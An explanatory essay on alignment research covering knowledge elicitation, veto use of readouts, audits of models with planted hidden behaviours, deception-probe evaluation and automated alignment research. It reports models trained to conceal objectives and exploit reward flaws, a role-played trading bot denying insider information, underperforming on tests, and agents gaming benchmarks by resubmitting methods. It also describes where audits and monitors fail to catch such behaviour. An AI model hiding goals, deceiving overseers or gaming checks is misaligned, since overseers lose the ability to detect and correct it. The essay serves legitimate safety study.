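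But a consistent set of answers could describe what a person would believe. Someone fooled by the SmartVault's video believes that the diamond is there, that the camera works and that nobody has entered the room. These beliefs are consistent, and a human simulator, which answers as a person would, would report all of them. Consistency checks might expose the simulator on subjects where people's judgements are predictably inconsistent, since it should make the same mistakes.

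Researchers can also train on the checks by accident. If they try 50 probes and keep the most consistent one, they have selected it for passing the checks. They should choose the probe first and save some of the checks for a final test.

### Narrow questions about the near future

People can also ask a model for facts that are easier to report correctly. In an appendix on narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues describe how factual questions about the near future might replace judgements about whether a plan will turn out well in the long run.

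Suppose a plan's predicted video shows people living safe, ordinary lives. The normal explanation is that the people are safe and working cameras recorded them. But the video might not come from the cameras, or a camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The people might be actors, machines built to look human, or the original people with tiny computers controlling their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The readout only has to show that the normal explanation is false, not how the scene was faked.

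Christiano and colleagues suggest extending such answers into the far future through a chain of delegation. A person considers how each possible action would affect them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they would be fed and unhurt. They then choose the future version of themselves, or the other person, they would most trust to make the next judgement. The AI system predicts whom that person would choose, and repeats this for many steps. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would prefer.

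People at the start of the chain don't have to judge the distant future. The AI system doesn't have to predict their eventual values in detail, as long as it keeps them safe and preserves their resources and options. But small errors can accumulate. If each daily step has a one in 10,000 chance of an irreversible error, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 31%. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of risk unavoidable, because people without AI also rely on their future selves to judge well. They offer the scheme as an illustration rather than a finished design.

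A committee can ask narrow questions without using the whole chain. Before adopting a fifty-year plan for a power grid, it could ask whether the meters will still show the true load in a year, and whether the operators will still be able to shut the new system down. Such questions can catch plans that soon cause harm or become hard to reverse.

Narrow questions miss slow, subtle influence. In one of ARC's examples, a person watches a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong on any day in between. ARC's tentative remedy is to compare the advert's effect with the effects of many others that the person would have thought equally harmless. If almost all the others lead the person to reject paperclips, the unusual result is suspect. This comparison requires the model to answer questions about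 events that never happen, and Christiano and colleagues say that getting such answers may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK.

The answers also still need a trustworthy readout. Asking about tomorrow instead of the next century makes the model more likely to represent the right answer, but it does nothing to ensure that the readout gives that answer. In the SmartVault, for example, "Has someone tampered with the camera?" is a narrow question, and a human simulator still gets it wrong.

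### Using a readout only as a veto

People who can't establish that a readout is trustworthy can use it to reject plans but never to approve them. Reviewers first judge each plan on other evidence, without seeing the readout. They then check the readout only for the plans they approved, and drop any plan for which it indicates harm. Christiano and colleagues note that people who learn that a plan involves tampering can reject it without understanding how the tampering would work.

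Suppose reviewers approve 100 plans, 98 safe and two harmful. Each safe plan brings a gain of 1 and each harmful plan a loss of 40. A useful readout stops half the harmful plans and 10% of the safe ones, while a human simulator never objects to a plan the reviewers have approved. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the reviewers grow careless because they rely on the readout, so that five of the 100 plans they approve are harmful.

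| Review and readout | Safe plans carried out | Harmful plans carried out | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review, no readout | 98 | 2 | 18 |
| Careful review, useful readout | 88.2 | 1 | 48.2 |
| Careful review, human simulator | 98 | 2 | 18 |
| Careless review, useful readout | 85.5 | 2.5 | −14.5 |
| Careless review, human simulator | 95 | 5 | −105 |

With careful review, the useful readout's false alarms cost 9.8 in missed opportunities, but stopping one harmful plan saves 40. If a share h of approved plans is harmful, and the readout stops a share d of the harmful plans and f of the safe ones, the veto is worth having when

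h × d × L > (1 − h) × f × B

where L is the loss from a harmful plan and B the gain from a safe one. In this example, L has to be more than 9.8 times B. If the possible loss is smaller, people can treat an objection as a reason to look again at the plan instead of dropping it.

If the reviewers remain careful, the readout's misses add no danger, because the reviewers would have carried out every plan that goes ahead even without the readout. Even the human simulator is harmless in this role, though it doesn't help.

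False alarms can be dangerous if doing nothing is dangerous. If a false alarm leads a city to drop a sound plan for a flood barrier, the city remains exposed to floods, and its next-best plan may be worse. B should therefore include any harm the plan would have prevented.

People can easily lose the protection. In the table, more harmful plans go ahead under careless review with a useful readout than under careful review without one. People also lose the protection if they search for plans that the readout will pass, or revise a rejected plan until the readout no longer flags it, because they are then using the readout to approve plans. They can guard against this by limiting resubmissions and requiring independent evidence that a revision has removed the danger.

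## Auditing models and automating alignment research

A company that audits a new model before release searches for hidden goals and other behaviour the developers did not intend, partly by using readouts. A readout used as a veto protects people when it raises an alarm, but the company also has to decide what to conclude when there is no alarm.

If a readout suggests a hidden goal, people can work out how that goal would change the model's behaviour and set up situations where the change should appear. The finding is a hypothesis with a high or medium grade, depending on how easily people can create those situations. No comparable test exists when the readout indicates that there is no hidden goal, because that claim covers every situation the model might meet. Good behaviour in the situations people tried is only weak evidence about the rest, and weaker still if the model can recognise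 a test. The claim therefore gets a low grade or none.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran one of these auditing games with a model that secretly exploited flaws in the scoring used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. That is encouraging, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In another game, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

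A team of people can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was correct.

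The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only ask questions. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had another language model write the openings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

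Sometimes a readout still gave the agent the key idea. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by asking questions, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. The readout suggested a hypothesis, and testing a wrong one would have taken only a few questions. However, many wrong leads can lower the success rate. One tool altered activations to make the models more honest, but it often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate with it fell to 22.3%.

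All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the results don't show how far to trust an agent's report that a model has no hidden behaviour. They do show how often the agent misses a behaviour that is there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, tests all ten guesses properly and finds that none is right. On the easiest models, the agent with the best tool succeeded 87% of the time. If the auditor's model is like those, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls to about 1.5%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22%, and the chance would fall only to about 8%.

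These models differed mainly in how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour, and nobody knows which of them a naturally arising goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of what it represents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also finds that such changes are concentrated, and isolates a planted behaviour by keeping only the main direction in which the weights changed. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might leave no single change to isolate.

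### A second persona that reviews the first

Another approach is to get the report from the model itself. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of weights that stay off while the model answers a user. These weights are then switched on, and the model reviews its answer as a second, "honest" persona. The review is ordinary text, but it is a readout in a broad sense because the persona can use the internal states behind the original answer.

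Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a public copy of the model from the Marks game. This model had learned habits that suited invented flaws in its training reward, such as mentioning a country's population when it was irrelevant. The persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that showed a planted habit and cleared 95.3% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 96.0%. Without the persona, the model never reported a habit, but it had been trained not to. A fairer comparison is an ordinary model given only the answers, which was 72.2% accurate. The gap suggests that the persona uses information that is not in the text, though part of the gap may be due to the ordinary model's lack of training as a reviewer.

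The persona often named the habit it had detected, and people can check whether the model has that habit. If the persona reports that the model adds populations to get a higher score from its reward model, people can ask this model and an ordinary one a few hundred questions about countries and count how often each gives a population. The claim deserves a high grade because it can be tested this way.

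Half the answers in the test showed a planted habit. If only one in 1,000 did, the persona would flag about 48 answers per 1,000, of which only about one would be a real case. That may be acceptable if people investigate the flags. About one in 28,000 of the answers it cleared would be a real case, but only if the persona misses natural misbehaviour as rarely as it misses the planted kind.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. The persona was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, so the persona would have nothing to report. They have not tested the method on other kinds of misalignment, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned during training.

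The training labels also raise the problem of the evaluation simulator, because another AI model wrote the reviews that the persona learned from. Dietz and colleagues realised that the persona might learn to imitate a reviewer who sees only the answer, so they showed the reviewer two answers to the same task, one produced under neutral instructions and one under instructions meant to provoke misbehaviour, and told it which was which. This reviewer is like ARC's better-informed person, and a persona that imitated the reviewer would still fit the training data. But the persona named planted habits that appeared in none of its training reviews, which imitation doesn't easily explain.

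### Labelling deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Evaluating such a probe requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples, because whether an example is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends.

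Strategic deception can be difficult to tell from a learned reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out to play. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name that way. A probe that detects this reflex might not detect a plan to mislead someone, and vice versa.

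Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip and can trade on it against company policy. The bot's boss then asks whether it had inside information. If the bot denies it, the model may be deceiving someone or may only be writing dialogue for a character who lies. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark that cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. It replied with stage directions as well as speech, as if writing fiction. When they asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

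A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed its belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, although a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

Some researchers take their labels from the model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful but incomplete, because it labels any deception the model does not write down as "honest". A detector that recognised only the written statements would then score very well.

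A probe trained on role-played lies may also detect real ones, as Smith and colleagues accept, but a high score is evidence only about the kinds of lie in the test. An alarm is again easier to check than its absence. If a probe gives an alarm when the trading bot denies receiving a tip, people can read the bot's messages to find out whether it received one. If the probe gives no alarm for a year, they can't tell whether the bot is honest or deceives people in a way the probe doesn't detect.

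### Three kinds of alignment research

Better audits will take more research, and many people hope AI systems can do much of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The table adds a grade for each kind, based on the six questions applied earlier to claims extracted from models.

| Kind of research | Example | How people check it | Grade |
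|---|---|---|---|
| Work with a measurable score | Make a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes | Run a benchmark | High |
| Ordinary empirical science | Find out whether auditing tools can detect hidden objectives | Experiments, interpretation and new predictions | Medium to high |
| Conceptual research | Argue that a body of evidence shows a new model is safe | Thinking and debate | Low or none |

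The category does not depend on how much insight the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because people could test it with observations and mathematics. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds of research but worries more about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling questions in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

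### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the kind of work that is easiest to check. It covered ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

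The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that work on all of them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score about 19%, although its ordinary average would be 54%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

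The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

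A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. The monitor may have missed other cheating, but the unseen benchmark gives some protection against it, because a method that got lucky on the first set of benchmarks would probably do worse on a new one.

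A benchmark score can rise without an improvement in the behaviour people care about. Chen and colleagues give MASK as an example of a public benchmark for deception, but Smith and colleagues doubt that its prompts show real deception. The claim that a method raises the MASK score is highly checkable, while the claim that it makes the model less likely to deceive its users deserves a lower grade. Chen and colleagues also say that their benchmarks are only proxies and that the results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise.

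### Two rejected papers

Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave each question to an agent, again built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

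The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems without help. But they gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests and rarely went back to them. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

One of the mistakes concerned readouts. The agent had to find a way to detect when new data differed from the data a model was suited to. It tried six statistics based on the model's internals, found that none helped, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An auditor would make the same mistake by declaring that a model has no hidden goal because six probes found nothing.

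Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the failures recurred. Both questions could be tested by experiment, so in Carlsmith's terms the agents failed at ordinary science and had not yet reached conceptual research. The reviewers caught the errors because they had spent months on the same questions.

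All these results come from what AI systems wrote and did, not from readouts of their internals, but the same checks would apply to a readout. If a tool found an idea for a training method in a model's activations, the same benchmarks could test it. If the tool instead produced a sweeping negative conclusion, someone would need Nguyen's knowledge to see what was wrong with it.

### Whether checkable work is enough

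Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will take conceptual research that nobody can test at the time. But he thinks people may not need much of it to build an AI system that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that a lot of empirical work would be enough for that step, and that the resulting system could then help with the rest.

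Empirical work can also test the methods people use to judge research they can't easily check. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the system to reach those results. If a way of supervising AI systems passed such tests in many fields, people would have more reason to use it on conceptual questions. This is the sandwiching method again, and it works only where somebody knows the right answers. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy and futurism, but he thinks philosophers agree enough about what makes an argument good to allow narrower tests.

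Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more pessimistic. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Probes of a model's internals don't solve the problem, since someone has to judge what the results imply about how the model will behave.

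Combining results from several tests can also cause errors, because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe, a safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each of five tests 25% of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all five, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all five assume that natural misbehaviour looks like planted misbehaviour, and there is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case an unsafe model would pass them all. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%, and a hundred more tests based on the same assumption would barely lower it.

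Bowkis and colleagues argue that science usually recovers from bad judgement, but that alignment research may not get the same chance. Their example of recovery is the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists believed in it for decades, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon it. In alignment research, an assessment that is too optimistic could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that people can ultimately judge research into AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment.

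The two sides agree on a good deal. Carlsmith says that even the case for trusting the first automated researcher would be partly conceptual, because people have to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. Bowkis and colleagues see training on easier tasks and relying on generalisation as one of the two leading approaches. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can make the early judgements well enough themselves. The two experiments with agents don't settle this, because in both a benchmark or an expert could catch the errors.

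Empirical work can do more to reveal danger than to rule it out. Carlsmith notes that automated research could be valuable for producing evidence of danger even if it never leads to a safe superintelligence. If an agent finds a situation in which a model sabotages its owner's work, other people can repeat the experiment and confirm the sabotage, however unreliable the agent is. A safety assessment has to show that no such situation matters, including those nobody has thought of, and people can't test that claim before they release the model, no matter how many agents or experiments they use.
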